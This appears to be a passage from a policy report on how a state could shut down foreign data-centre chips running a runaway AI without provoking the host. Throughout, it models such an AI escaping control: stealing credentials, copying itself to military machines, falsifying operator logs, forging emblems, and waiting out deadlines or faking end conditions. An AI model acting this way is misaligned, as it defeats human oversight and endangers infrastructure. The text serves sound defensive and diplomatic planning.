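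The runaway system might survive on any machine that the acting state leaves running. The agents in the July escape stole credentials as they spread, and a system with the army's passwords could copy itself to the army's chips before anyone disconnected the companies' 3,000 chips. A published rule that military computers are off limits makes this worse, because a capable system could read it too.

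The host can reduce the risk by isolating the spared machines itself. Its engineers could cut the army's cabinets off from the rest of the building, leave the army's own lines open, and search the machines for copies of the AI. Soldiers would keep their computers, and no foreigner would touch them. The host has good reason to do this properly, because a runaway AI in its army's network is a more serious problem for the host than for anyone abroad.

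How much a search is worth depends on how thorough and how honest it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a copy has reached the army's chips, and that a search would find it four times out of five. If the host reports a clean result, the chance that a copy remains is about 2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022

If the host would hide a positive result half the time, perhaps because it was embarrassed or wanted to keep the model, it would report a clean search 60% of the time when a copy was present. After a clean report, the chance that a copy remained would be about 6%. This figure and the earlier one are both below 10%, but neither may satisfy an acting state that believes a single surviving copy could restart the emergency.

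Isolation is also hard to achieve. Acton warns that even physically separating a network from all others doesn't fully protect it, and that malicious software meant for one military network can accidentally spread to another. A network that handles both nuclear and conventional operations is particularly exposed because it probably connects to many others. If the army's machines need live data from outside, the host's engineers can't cut them off completely without causing the outage they were meant to avoid.

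The acting state will sometimes have to accept this risk. Leaving a 6% chance that a copy survives may be wiser than disabling a nuclear-armed host's warning system, particularly if the acting state can ask for another search the next day. If the host has no nuclear weapons and the spared machines handle payroll, it makes more sense to ask the host to switch them off for an afternoon.

### If everything is military

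Once a host knows that the acting state will spare military computers, it has an incentive to call more of its computers military. It could declare all 20,000 chips essential to national defence, and the acting state would have to abandon the shutdown or break its word. The declaration might even be honest, since Clancy and Naugle describe rival states racing to build AI into their armed forces, and the army may have a contract to use the model on the companies' chips.

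Falsely labelling a commercial data centre as military is risky for its host. In an armed conflict, the law protects civilian objects from direct attack but allows attacks on military objectives, so the label would help the host's enemies justify bombing the data centre. After Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, customers would notice that risk too. A host that expects war soon might therefore use the label sparingly, but one that expects no war and very much wants to keep its best model running might still use it falsely.

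The label "essential civilian" is cheaper to abuse because it makes nothing a target.

The two states could try to agree beforehand on which functions to protect, such as missile warning or emergency calls, regardless of who owns the machines. Acton expects that negotiators would have similar trouble defining the scope of any agreement to keep cyber operations away from nuclear command systems, because so many systems are dual-use. But an imperfect definition can still be useful. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would not steal intellectual property online for commercial gain, although that category is also imprecise. Three years later, an American counterintelligence agency judged that Chinese cyber activity had fallen and was mostly directed at defence contractors and technology firms.

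A quota would avoid the need for a definition. The host could protect, say, 10% of the chips at each site for any reason, provided that it chose them before a crisis. It would have to decide which computers mattered most to it, as governments already do. Of the 709 systems in Daejeon, only 40, about 6%, were in the top grade. At the example site, a 10% quota would cover 2,000 chips, which is enough to protect either the army's chips or half of the civil ministries' chips, but not both.

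Any promise to spare military and government computers needs an exception for machines that are running the runaway system. The acting state could promise to leave even those to the host's engineers for a fixed number of hours. If the acting state announces the exception beforehand, the host would be much less alarmed than if it discovered during the shutdown that the promise had been broken.

### A red cross for computers

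Exemptions would be easier to respect if the protected machines carried a recognisable mark. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem for hospitals and relief agencies, modelled on the red cross painted on ambulances. Software could read the emblem and check that it was genuine. D’Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL’s lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, emphasise that it is not a security tool. It would make existing legal protection visible but create no new protection, according to ICTjournal's *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques* (2026).

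The emblem is still some way from use, and states have yet to write it into law. In October 2024, the states party to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross and Red Crescent societies encouraged the ICRC to continue consulting on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most of the internet's technical standards, started a working group in July 2025. On July 9, 2026, the ICRC presented the project in Geneva and began testing a prototype developed partly at the university ETH Zurich. According to SRF's *Digitales Rotes Kreuz*, it was still undecided then who would confirm that an organisation is really humanitarian. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has scheduled a technical report for January 2028 under its work item *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. The ICRC was still promoting the project in November 2026, when *The Digital Emblem* (2026)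 announced its selection as an outstanding case at an internet conference in China.

Even a finished emblem would cover little of what an acting state needs to spare. The ICRC intends it for medical and humanitarian services during armed conflict, so an army could use it for field hospitals but not for missile-warning computers. The "soft targets" objection would apply most strongly to a separate mark for warning systems, because those systems are lawful and very attractive targets in wartime.

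Some of the engineering could still be useful. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a July draft for the working group, sets out what such marks must be able to do and lists possible uses well beyond the Red Cross, including diplomatic pouches and UN peacekeepers. For some of these uses, checking for a mark must be undetectable, because the owner could otherwise treat every check as a warning of an imminent attack. An acting state would want the same property, so that it could look for protected machines without alerting the runaway system. The draft also describes ways to prove afterwards that a mark was visible at the time of a violation, which a host could use to show that the acting state had no excuse for overlooking a hospital's mark.

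Forgery is a greater danger here than in an ordinary war. A runaway system that had stolen a hospital's cryptographic keys could mark its own machines as belonging to the hospital. Fainchtein and colleagues require any authorisation system to allow for stolen keys, for example by making credentials expire quickly, but a runaway system that copies itself within hours might need working credentials for only an afternoon.

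The emblem also works poorly for shared hosting. The working group currently requires each mark to identify its machine or service by an internet domain name. That is enough for an operator who is blocking accounts or network traffic, but a technician cutting power can't tell from it which of 625 cabinets holds the hospital's records, and the location may change whenever the cloud provider moves the workload. Unless the operator kept an up-to-date list of which machines each name refers to, someone who meant to respect the emblem could still take the hospital's records offline by cutting power to the wrong cabinet.

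## What could host observers verify, and when would they help?

Host observers could help catch mistakes. An engineer from the host state standing beside the technician might notice in time that the cabinet holds a hospital's records. Their presence is also evidence of intent. In the earlier calculation, it changed the host's belief more than anything else the acting state offered, because few attackers would let observers in. The strength of that evidence depends on what observers can see, and much of a shutdown happens inside machines that look the same from outside no matter what is done to them.

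### What can they see?

Host observers can be present in the data centre, serve as liaison officers in the acting state's operations room, or review the records after the shutdown.

| | At the data centre | In the operations room | In the records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Which cabinets go dark | The target list and each change to it | Whether the outage matched the list |
| Data taken | Drives and laptops that people carry out | Orders to copy files, if staff give them openly | Unusual traffic leaving the site |
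| Tools left behind | Devices plugged into the machines | Very little | Altered software, if examiners recognise it |
| Restoration | Which machines start again | When the order to reconnect goes out | When each customer got its service back |
| What stays hidden | Commands sent from abroad | A second team in another room | Anything that nobody recorded |

An observer in the data centre can count the cabinets that have been shut down, check that the army's cabinets are still running and search the technicians' bags. But if the acting state works from abroad, there may be no technicians to watch. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes, and an observer walking between the cabinets would not notice. The operator's network equipment would record the traffic, so the observer needs a colleague who can read those records, preferably from equipment that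 the runaway system has not reached.

A liaison officer learns more about decisions. If the target list grows overnight from 94 cabinets to 97, the officer can ask why and telephone the answer to the host's defence ministry while the host can still act on it. However, the acting state controls what the officer sees. It could run a second team in another room, and an officer who had seen only ordinary disconnection orders would honestly report that there were no others.

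Examining the records is the best way to look for leftover tools, because examiners can take weeks over it. They can compare the software on each of the 375 servers with clean copies. This can't help the host decide at four in the morning whether missiles are coming. But a binding promise to hand over the records may make the host slightly more willing to wait, since an attacker would be promising evidence against itself.

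### Making the records hard to rewrite

The acting state will keep its own log of the operation, but the host has no reason to trust it unless something prevents later editing. It helps if an officer digitally signs each entry with a secret key, because anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone deleted the entry for 2:20, the fingerprint in the next entry would not match the entry now before it.

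The acting state holds the secret key, so it could still replace the entire log the next day. To rule this out, it can send the latest fingerprint every five minutes to an independent time-stamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the result. The acting state then has at most five minutes to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

A signed log can still contain false entries. For example, a technician could copy a drive at 2:20 and log "checked cabling". The host therefore needs a second record that the acting state did not write, such as the observer's notebook or the operator's cameras. Because the runaway system may have tampered with the operator's own logs, a record from outside the building is especially useful, such as the power company's meter readings. Suppose the site draws 30 megawatts, and each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts. Cutting power to 3,000 chips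 would lower the reading by about 4.5 megawatts, while cutting power to the whole site would lower it by 30. The readings cannot identify which chips were shut down, but they would reveal a shutdown much larger than the one logged.

### Proving that the target list came first

After the operation, the acting state may want to prove that it disconnected only what it had planned to. It could publish the target list's cryptographic fingerprint beforehand, since publishing the list itself would warn the runaway system.

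Suppose the list reads "cabinets 201 to 294". The acting state adds a long random number to the text and runs both through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint at 1:50 and begins disconnecting at 2:00. A week later it publishes the list and the random number, and anyone can run them through the same function to check that the fingerprint matches. If the acting state had also switched off cabinet 570, one of the army's, it could not now add 570 to the list, because the new text would have a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second list with the same fingerprint.

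The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a laptop could fingerprint all 532 possible runs of 94 neighbouring cabinets at a 625-cabinet site in less than a second and see which one matched. With a random number of 128 binary digits, a guesser would have to check more than 10^38 possibilities for each run.

The acting state could still cheat by publishing fingerprints for many different lists and later revealing only the most flattering list. It should therefore register a single fingerprint where other governments have agreed to watch. If the runaway system moves and the list has to grow, the state should register a new fingerprint before it touches the added cabinets.

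The method also works when the system has spread to several countries. The acting state can fingerprint each country's list separately, then publish a single fingerprint of those fingerprints. Each host can later check its own list without seeing the others.

This proves that the list existed before the operation began. To check whether the acting state kept to it, observers need records of what actually went offline. Even those records wouldn't show that the list was drawn up in good faith. An attacker who wanted to stop the host's best model could list only the cabinets running it, shut down nothing else, and then reveal a list that matches the fingerprint.

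### How states already watch one another

Governments have decades of practice admitting foreigners they don't trust. Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), one country flies an unarmed aircraft with cameras over another. The host country may put two flight monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one more monitor for each station where the crew operates a sensor. The visitors give at least 72 hours' notice and submit their route at least 24 hours before the flight. The host may inspect the aircraft before the flight. Covers block the sensors on the way to and from the agreed starting point, and nobody can remove them from inside the aircraft. Both countries sign a report before the visitors leave, and the other treaty members receive it within seven days. The host also gets a copy of all the data, according to *Treaty on Open Skies*, an overview by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative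 (NTI).

The negotiators evidently did not want to rely on what the monitors could see. An acting state could apply the idea of the covers by sending technicians with laptops whose sealed ports only the host's engineers can open. It could also leave the host a copy of everything the technicians recorded.

Open Skies has since lost its two most important members. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia's withdrawal took effect on December 18, 2021. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that no other member can now fly over either country under the treaty. The remaining 32 members pledged to continue. One complaint in a Russian bill on withdrawal was that the United States could still get the treaty's data from its NATO allies. A host state might likewise worry about who else would see what the technicians learned in its data centre.

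Host countries had already blocked observation flights at sensitive moments. According to NTI's overview, Russia cancelled an American flight in April 2014 to limit spying on its military activity around the Ukrainian border, and Turkey refused a Russian flight along the Syrian border in February 2016.

At sea, the host's representative can be in charge. A shiprider is an officer from a coastal state who travels on a foreign patrol vessel and supplies the legal authority to stop and search ships in that state's waters. Public Safety Canada's *Framework Agreement on Integrated Cross-Border Maritime Law Enforcement Operations* sets out a strict version that Canada and the United States adopted for the waters along their border. Joint crews may operate only under the direction of a host-country officer. In urgent cases, for example to stop someone destroying evidence, they may continue onto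 the neighbouring land but must notify the host's authorities as soon as practicable. Goods they seize generally stay in the host country unless its laws allow removal. Neither country may normally use, for unrelated purposes, information its officers gathered only in the other's territory, unless it has consent or its own laws require it.

If a data centre worked like this, a host officer would order the disconnection, foreign technicians would carry it out, and the drives would stay in the country, which would make the shutdown hard to mistake for an attack.

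More than 60 countries, including 12 Pacific island states, have some kind of maritime enforcement agreement with the United States, according to *Bilateral Maritime Law Enforcement Agreements* (2025), a legal note from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command. Host observers are becoming optional under some of these agreements. *Strengthening Pacific Security* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes an expanded agreement that lets the US Coast Guard enforce the law in Palau's waters with no Palauan officer on board. Micronesia has signed a similar agreement. It cannot fully police its more than one million square miles of sea alone, so requiring a Micronesian officer on every patrol would mean fewer patrols.

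The nearest precedent in computing is the "hunt forward" mission, in which American military specialists search another country's networks for intruders. U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber 101 Hunt Forward Operations* (2022) describes these missions as strictly defensive. The teams go only where a government has invited them, and they sit side by side with its staff. The command's head told Congress in the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that teams had deployed more than a hundred times in recent years, to over 30 countries, with more than two dozen missions in 2025.

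A host that has invited such a team may still wonder what information the team takes home. An American officer quoted in GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America* said the whole point of these missions is to "learn something on someone else's network" and use it to protect American ones. The information goes to the host, but also to the FBI and private companies. A government that needs foreign experts to find an intruder may not have staff who can tell exactly what those experts are doing.

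The Vienna Document 2011, a political agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, requires a state to announce a large military exercise 42 days ahead. If at least 13,000 troops take part, every other member may send two observers. An exercise held without warning to the troops involved is exempt from observation for its first 72 hours, which is much longer than a six-hour shutdown. A state can also avoid observation by keeping an exercise just under the troop threshold. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, and NATO governments suspected that the real number was much higher.

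Russia suspended the Vienna Document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and abandoned it permanently that March, after invading Ukraine, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Armenia and Azerbaijan apply it only in part, while many other members still use it. Shortly before the invasion, Russia refused to let Latvia inspect two regions in western Russia. Latvia's defence minister called the pandemic "a poor excuse" and suspected that Russia had something to hide, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*.

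That is only one case, but it suggests a use for standing agreements. A state may have innocent reasons for keeping observers out of an operation, but if it had already promised to admit them, a refusal would give the host more reason to suspect its intent.

Such promises may be harder to get for computers than for tanks. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) reports research finding that rival states are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises, because they want to keep their capabilities secret. Friendly states are more open to observation. Miotto expects rivals to benefit more from contact points that officials can call after an incident.

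### Why would a willing host need convincing?

Open Skies monitors board an aircraft that their government has allowed in, and Palau's officers sail as shipriders on ships that Palau has welcomed. Nobody has put a shiprider on a ship that the coastal state had ordered out of its waters. A government willing to send an observer to a shutdown has mostly agreed to it already, so it needs less reassurance, while a government that believes it is under attack is more likely to send soldiers than an observer.

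The acting state can offer to admit observers without knowing whether the host will accept. But a refused offer is much weaker evidence than having observers present, because an attacker who expects a refusal can make the same offer. The offer is more convincing if the host could accept it immediately, with a named officer to contact and a site already open to observers.

Observers are still useful when the host government is divided. Its foreign ministry may have approved the shutdown without its generals' knowledge. A diplomat's assurance may not convince the generals, but a report from an officer they chose might. The acting state should therefore ask for an observer from whichever part of the government is most suspicious.

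Observers could also help when the host state gets little notice. A ministry told at 3:00 a.m. that a runaway AI is operating on 3,000 chips cannot responsibly consent by 3:15, but it can send an observer. Its lawyers may object that sending one could look like consent, which would excuse the acting state's breach of sovereignty. The acting state could remove most of this difficulty by stating in writing that an observer's attendance does not imply consent or waive any claim for damages.

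An allied host may believe the explanation at once but still want observers, because its parliament will ask what foreigners were doing in the building. Allies can also arrange observation quickly. If a hunt forward team is already working beside the host's staff, those staff could be the first observers.

Third states may doubt the account even when the host accepts it. China objects to America's shiprider agreements, arguing that a coastal state cannot hand its authority to another country. USINDOPACOM replies that the partner's officials always know, consent and take part, but outsiders have more difficulty checking this when none of those officials is on the ship. If a Chinese company were renting some of the 3,000 chips, Beijing might likewise suspect the host and the acting state of working together against it, and the host's observers would do little to change its mind.

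Published evidence would help more in that case. Rudd notes that hunt forward missions often lead to the public release of malware samples. After a shutdown, the two governments could similarly publish traces of the runaway system's activity, though not the model itself, for sceptical engineers elsewhere to examine.

### Delay, secrets and staged visits

Open Skies gives a host three days to prepare, but a runaway system might copy itself elsewhere in three hours, so waiting for an observer to arrive could defeat the purpose of the operation. The host could instead use people who are already nearby. The Vienna Document lets a state appoint its embassy staff as observers, and a host could similarly send its defence attaché in the acting state's capital to the operations room there. For the data centre, it could name and train a local engineer in advance, much as Canada and the United States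 train their joint crews.

The acting state can also disconnect the machines immediately, leave them switched on, and let nobody touch them until the observer arrives. The observer would miss the disconnection but would be present for everything people do to the machines afterwards.

Secrecy is a harder problem to solve, especially in the operations room. A liaison officer who asks how the acting state found the 3,000 chips may discover that the state has been reading the operator's messages for a year. The acting state can reduce this risk by giving observers the cabinet numbers and tests that the host's engineers can run on the machines. If the engineers find the runaway system this way, the host doesn't need to know who found it first. An observer in the data centre needs little more than this information, so admitting one exposes fewer secrets than admitting a liaison officer to the operations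 room.

Observers may also see only what the acting state wants them to see. Open Skies flights can cover any point in the host's territory, and observers at a shutdown should have similar freedom to choose which machines to inspect. Even free choice is weak protection against careful tampering. If technicians had altered five of the 375 servers and observers examined 30 at random, they would have about a 66% chance of missing all five. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would have to examine nearly half the servers and recognise any tampering they saw.

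### Neutral observers

Observers from a country or organisation that both governments trust might convince third states that would dismiss the host's word. They would still need the host's permission to enter the data centre, but only the acting state's permission to enter the operations room. A Swiss engineer, for example, could watch the shutdown from the operations room even if the host had refused any involvement.

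The host may suspect that the acting state picked a friendly neutral. To reduce that suspicion, the two governments could agree on a list of neutral observers in peacetime and let the host choose from it in an emergency. The acting state will probably share less intelligence with a neutral than with an ally. Neutrals also don't know the building, so they would need someone to tell them which cabinets belong to the army.

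Running the register of fingerprints would be a much easier job for a neutral organisation because it requires no travel and reveals no secrets. If the host's defence ministry called at 3:30 to ask whether the acting state had finalised its target list before the first machine went offline, the duty clerk could confirm that a fingerprint had arrived at 1:50, without knowing what was on the list.

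## What should the acting state announce, and can a promised end be believed?

Only the acting state can tell the host what the operation is for and when it will end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains the most detailed model for such a statement. The paper drafts a treaty to halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone who breaks the ban. A state that takes one must publish a statement at the outset, or as soon as security permits. In it, the state must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets it is targeting, and commit to stopping once specified conditions are met.

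The article also bars states from using an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. The action must end promptly if the treaty's coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, if the chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or if the acting state decides that the threat has passed. An Executive Council reviews every action. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

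Host officials could use this as a checklist, but Article XII covers far more than emergency shutdowns. It permits cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. It applies when there is credible evidence that somebody is building forbidden AI or is about to, so the target could be a project that its owners fully control. A government could therefore issue a statement that satisfies the whole checklist while carrying out a missile strike. The article also rests on self-defence, including pre-emptive self-defence, which is the wrong legal ground for a message meant to calm the host.

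### Who decides that it is over?

A second version of the text, *Article XII*, is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the wording is the same, but the versions differ on who decides when an action ends. On the website, a body called AIAI verifies that the threat is over, and another called ISIA certifies that the forbidden work has stopped. The longer report gives both jobs to "the coalition". The website's use of two names may be a drafting slip, but in a real crisis the host would need to know whose certification ends the operation.

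In the coalition version, the Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it acts by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*. If it reviewed Protective Actions by the same rule and the United States had switched off chips in China, the United States could block a finding of abuse. In the website version, the Council also reports to a Conference of the Parties, which would at least bring the dispute before other governments.

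The review is also slow. A state accused of misusing Article XII has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply, and they think five may still be too long. A six-hour shutdown would be over before the acting state had to acknowledge the complaint.

The promise not to retaliate has a similar weakness. It binds only states that have joined the treaty, and it covers only actions that meet the article's requirements. The host would have to decide in the first hours, when it knows least, whether the shutdown meets them.

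### Letters to the Security Council

Governments already publish something like a Protective Action Statement. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it immediately to the Security Council, and states usually do so in a short public letter. In most of these letters, they explain the purpose of the force reasonably well but don't say when it will end.

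In a letter on October 7, 2001, the United States reported that it had begun military action in Afghanistan to prevent and deter further attacks. It named al-Qaeda's training camps and the Taliban's military installations as targets and promised to minimise civilian casualties, but warned that it might need to act against "other organizations and other States". The letter contained no end date or end condition, and American troops stayed until August 2021. The American letter of September 2014 about air strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria had no end date either.

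Iran came closer to a useful model in January 2020, after it retaliated for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani by firing missiles at a base in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran's foreign minister announced that it had taken "and concluded" proportionate measures in self-defence and did not want war. The United States could check whether the measures had concluded by watching for more missiles.

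But a promise about one operation doesn't rule out another. In June 2025 the United States told the Security Council that its strikes on Iran's nuclear sites were meant to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, and that it still wanted a deal. Eight months later it was at war with Iran. A defence ministry that reads "this operation ends at 8:00" will still wonder whether another will follow.

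Even a formulaic letter is worth sending, because sending none would count against the acting state. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a failure to report can suggest that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. A state that pleads necessity has no duty to write to the Council, but it can still send a signed and dated letter on the day of the shutdown, without mentioning Article 51.

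### When is a promise worth something?

In May 2025 India called its strikes on Pakistan "focused, measured and non-escalatory". A government planning a second wave could have used the same words. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982 that even when lying carries no direct penalty, messages can inform a listener whose interests partly match the speaker's, but they convey less as those interests diverge. A general assurance of goodwill is therefore weak evidence of limited intent, since an attacker would also want the host to stay calm.

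A claim is more credible if the host can catch a lie while it still has time to react. The night shift can check within minutes whether cabinets 201 to 294 are the ones that went offline, but nobody can check an assurance like "we have taken every care". The most valuable claims are those that an attacker could not truthfully make. If the acting state explains how to observe the runaway system on a particular server, the host's engineers can go and look. An attacker who had invented the emergency would have nothing to show them, unless it had planted a system there. The test would not expose an attacker exploiting a real emergency.

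Reputation can help too. The political scientist Anne Sartori argued that governments in a dispute often tell the truth because a state caught bluffing finds it harder to settle the next dispute by talking. An acting state that expects more runaway systems will want other hosts to believe it next time, and a head of government who has announced an end time on television has a personal stake in keeping to it. But reputation is weak protection against a state that expects the operation to leave it so strong that it no longer needs anyone's trust.

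The acting state can also give up its ability to break the promise, for example by law. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress has approved them (with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal). In 2011, Barack Obama's administration continued operations in Libya past the limit by arguing that the American role no longer amounted to "hostilities". The 60-day limit was clear, but the administration could interpret the term that determined whether it applied.

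Technical limits leave less room for interpretation than a promise. If the acting state needs access credentials to keep the machines disconnected, the data centre operator could issue credentials that expire at 8:00, and the host could check that setting for itself. The host would still worry about access it hadn't been told about, but it would no longer depend entirely on a foreign politician's word.

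### A date or a condition?

An end date is a fixed time at which the operation stops. An end condition is a verifiable event after which it stops, such as the removal of the runaway system from the 3,000 chips.

The date is easier to check because the host needs only a clock. But the danger may last longer than the acting state expected, and the state would then have to choose between breaking its promise and leaving the system alone. The system could also use a published date to plan how long to wait. A copy on another company's servers could stay inactive until just after the deadline, when people may have stopped looking for it.

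A condition for ending the shutdown fits the danger better, but the acting state can stretch it. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised the use of force in Libya to protect civilians. The following month, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that, to keep civilians protected, NATO had to continue its operations as long as Muammar Gaddafi was in power. The campaign ended in October, after his death. The three leaders may well have believed that no civilian was safe under Gaddafi. Such conditions are hard to trust because even an honest government can stretch one without thinking it has broken its word.

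The acting state could stretch "until the AI is no longer a threat" in the same way. It might conclude that the threat remains until the host passes a new safety law, hands over the model's weights, or proves that no copy survives anywhere, which is impossible. A better condition concerns only the named machines. For the example site, the acting state could promise to stop once the operator has saved a sealed copy of the system, erased the 375 servers and reinstalled their software from clean copies. The host's engineers can check each step.

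The system might also fake meeting the condition. If the acting state promised to stop after two hours without suspicious activity, a capable system could stay quiet for two hours. Erasing the servers is harder to fake, particularly if the engineers then restart them from clean software that the system has never accessed.

### An automatic end with public renewal

The two can work together if the operation ends by default and the acting state has to do something in public to prolong it. At the example site, the rules might be these:

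- The acting state disconnects the 3,000 chips at 2:00 and gives up control of them at 8:00, or earlier if the host's engineers confirm that the servers are clean.
- When its control ends, the machines stay disconnected until the host decides to reconnect them.
- The acting state can renew its control for up to six hours at a time. To do so it must publish a statement before the current period runs out, with new evidence that the host can test.
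- After three renewals, at 2:00 the next morning, it can continue only with the host's agreement.

Because the machines stay disconnected after the deadline, foreign control can end without releasing the AI. This removes much of the harm in publishing a date, since the AI gains little by waiting until 8:00 if the host's engineers will then erase it. A copy elsewhere could still wait out the deadline, so the acting state should promise to end only its control of the host's machines, and never its search for other copies.

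Renewals need a cap because they can become routine. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than 45 years. Each renewal was public, but none required evidence that Iran could check for itself.

Some invented but plausible figures show how much that requirement matters. Suppose the host puts the chance of a safety operation at 26%, the estimate it reached earlier after allowing for overlap between the first three signs. Suppose 80% of safety operations hand over control on time, and 30% of attacks do too, perhaps because the attacker already has the data it came for. When the acting state renews instead, the host's engineers can confirm that a runaway system is still active in 90% of safety operations but in only 10% of attacks, the ones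 that exploit a real emergency.

| What happens at 8:00 | Probability if safety | Probability if attack | Likelihood ratio | Host's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting state hands over control | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 48% |
| It renews, and the host's engineers confirm the danger | 18% | 7% | 2.6 | 47% |
| It renews, and they can confirm nothing | 2% | 63% | 0.03 | 1% |

On these figures, renewing the shutdown with evidence that the host can confirm is almost as reassuring as ending it on time. A sincere state that needs longer can therefore ask for more time without losing much trust, provided it has spent part of the first six hours preparing evidence for the engineers to examine. Renewing without such evidence destroys nearly all the trust the operation has built.

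None of this helps if the host wants its best model back regardless of the consequences and reconnects the chips at 8:01. The acting state would then have to accept the risk or begin a new operation despite the host's explicit refusal. It should not present this second operation as a continuation of the first, because the host would be right to see it as different.

### Stuxnet's hidden date

Stuxnet, the virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was programmed to stop spreading on June 24, 2012. A security company in Belarus discovered the virus in June 2010, and outside researchers found the date by analyzing its code. Until then, only the people who built Stuxnet knew about this limit.

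Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on counterterrorism and cybersecurity, told *Smithsonian* magazine in 2012 that the care taken to limit Stuxnet's effects made it look like the work of Washington lawyers. Its makers may have wanted to avoid needless damage. But Stuxnet's programmed end date could not affect what Iran believed during the attack, because Iran did not know the date existed.

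Knowing about it might not have helped much. Researchers at the security company Symantec later found an older version that stopped spreading on July 4, 2009. According to the timestamp in its code, the makers had built the next version on June 22, twelve days before the old one expired. An Iranian official who had somehow learned of the first date would have expected relief just as the more aggressive version arrived. (A built-in date can also serve a benign purpose, as when police scheduled the removal of the criminal software Emotet.)

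An acting state that builds an expiry time into its tools should therefore tell the host about it, let the host's engineers inspect it, and promise to replace expiring tools only through the public renewal procedure.

### A model statement

For the 20,000-chip site, the acting state might send the host this message at 2:05. It meets Article XII's four requirements and adds an end date, a way to check the claims and an offer to admit observers.

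| Text | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "At 02:00 we cut off 3,000 AI chips at your data centre from all networks. They are in cabinets 201 to 294 and still have power." | The acting state admits what it did, and the night shift can check the details. |
| "They are running an AI system that its operator no longer controls. It has broken into the controls of our power grid." | This gives the purpose as a fact about the machines and doesn't criticise the host. |
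| "The system falsifies the operator's logs, which will look normal. The attached test will show your engineers that it is running." | The operator may honestly deny that anything was wrong. An attacker with no runaway system could not easily supply a test that works. |
| "We did not intend to affect any other machine. If another has stopped, tell us and we will help restore it." | Accidents happen. The wording doesn't reveal whether the acting state knows which cabinets the army uses. |
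| "Our armed forces are not taking part, and we have not raised their alert level." | The host fears that missiles will follow, and it can watch the acting state's bases. |
| "We are acting out of necessity and accuse your government of nothing." | One legal ground is enough, and this one leaves the host blameless. |
| "Our control ends at 08:00, or earlier if your engineers confirm that the servers are clean. You will then decide when to reconnect them. Full service may take another ten hours." | The host gets a date and a condition. It also learns that a slow restart is not a broken promise. |
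| "We will extend this only by public statement, with new evidence, for six hours at a time. After 02:00 tomorrow we will need your agreement." | Silence ends the operation, and the host knows the longest it can last without its consent. |
| "We ask for nothing in return. Please send an observer. Our duty officer will stay on this line." | A blackmailer would make a demand here. The host can accept the offer of an observer at once. |
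| "The neutral registry received a fingerprint of this message at 01:50." | The host can confirm that the acting state set the deadline before anyone objected to it. |

The message omits adjectives such as "limited" or "peaceful", because the host can judge from the facts whether the shutdown fits them. It also omits any warning about what will happen if the host interferes. Such a warning might deter a hasty reconnection, but it would turn the explanation into a threat.

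Every line of the announcement has to be true when the acting state sends it. If the state has quietly put its air force on alert in case of retaliation, it should delete the sentence about alert levels or, better, admit and explain the alert. The host will probably notice the aircraft, and one false line would make it doubt the other nine. Staff should also prepare a version for each likely outcome, since nobody will have time to redraft if 3,200 chips go offline instead of 3,000. They can register every version's fingerprint beforehand, as long as they label each with the outcome it covers.

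### Who hears it first?

The acting state should call the host's head of government and its defence ministry at the same time. If only the foreign ministry gets the call, the generals may spend the first half hour studying an unexplained outage. The operator also needs to know within minutes, so that it doesn't switch off the 17,000 clean chips as a precaution. The acting state should next call any nuclear-armed ally of the host, because that ally may also be wondering whether an attack has begun.

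The private version includes the cabinet numbers and the engineers' test. Publishing those would help copies of the runaway system elsewhere avoid detection, and might expose the weakness that let the system in. The public version needs only the purpose, the number of chips, the 8:00 deadline, the terms of renewal and a statement that the host has received more detail. The two versions must not contradict each other. If the public hears "six hours" and the ministry has heard "until the system is gone", the host will assume that one of them is a lie.

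The acting state can wait an hour or two before publishing its announcement, so that the host's leaders can address their own citizens first. Citizens will find it easier to stay calm if they don't first learn of the operation from a foreign broadcast. But the acting state shouldn't keep the end date private for long. A promise that only a few diplomats have heard is easy to break, so the date constrains the acting state only once its own public and other governments know about it.

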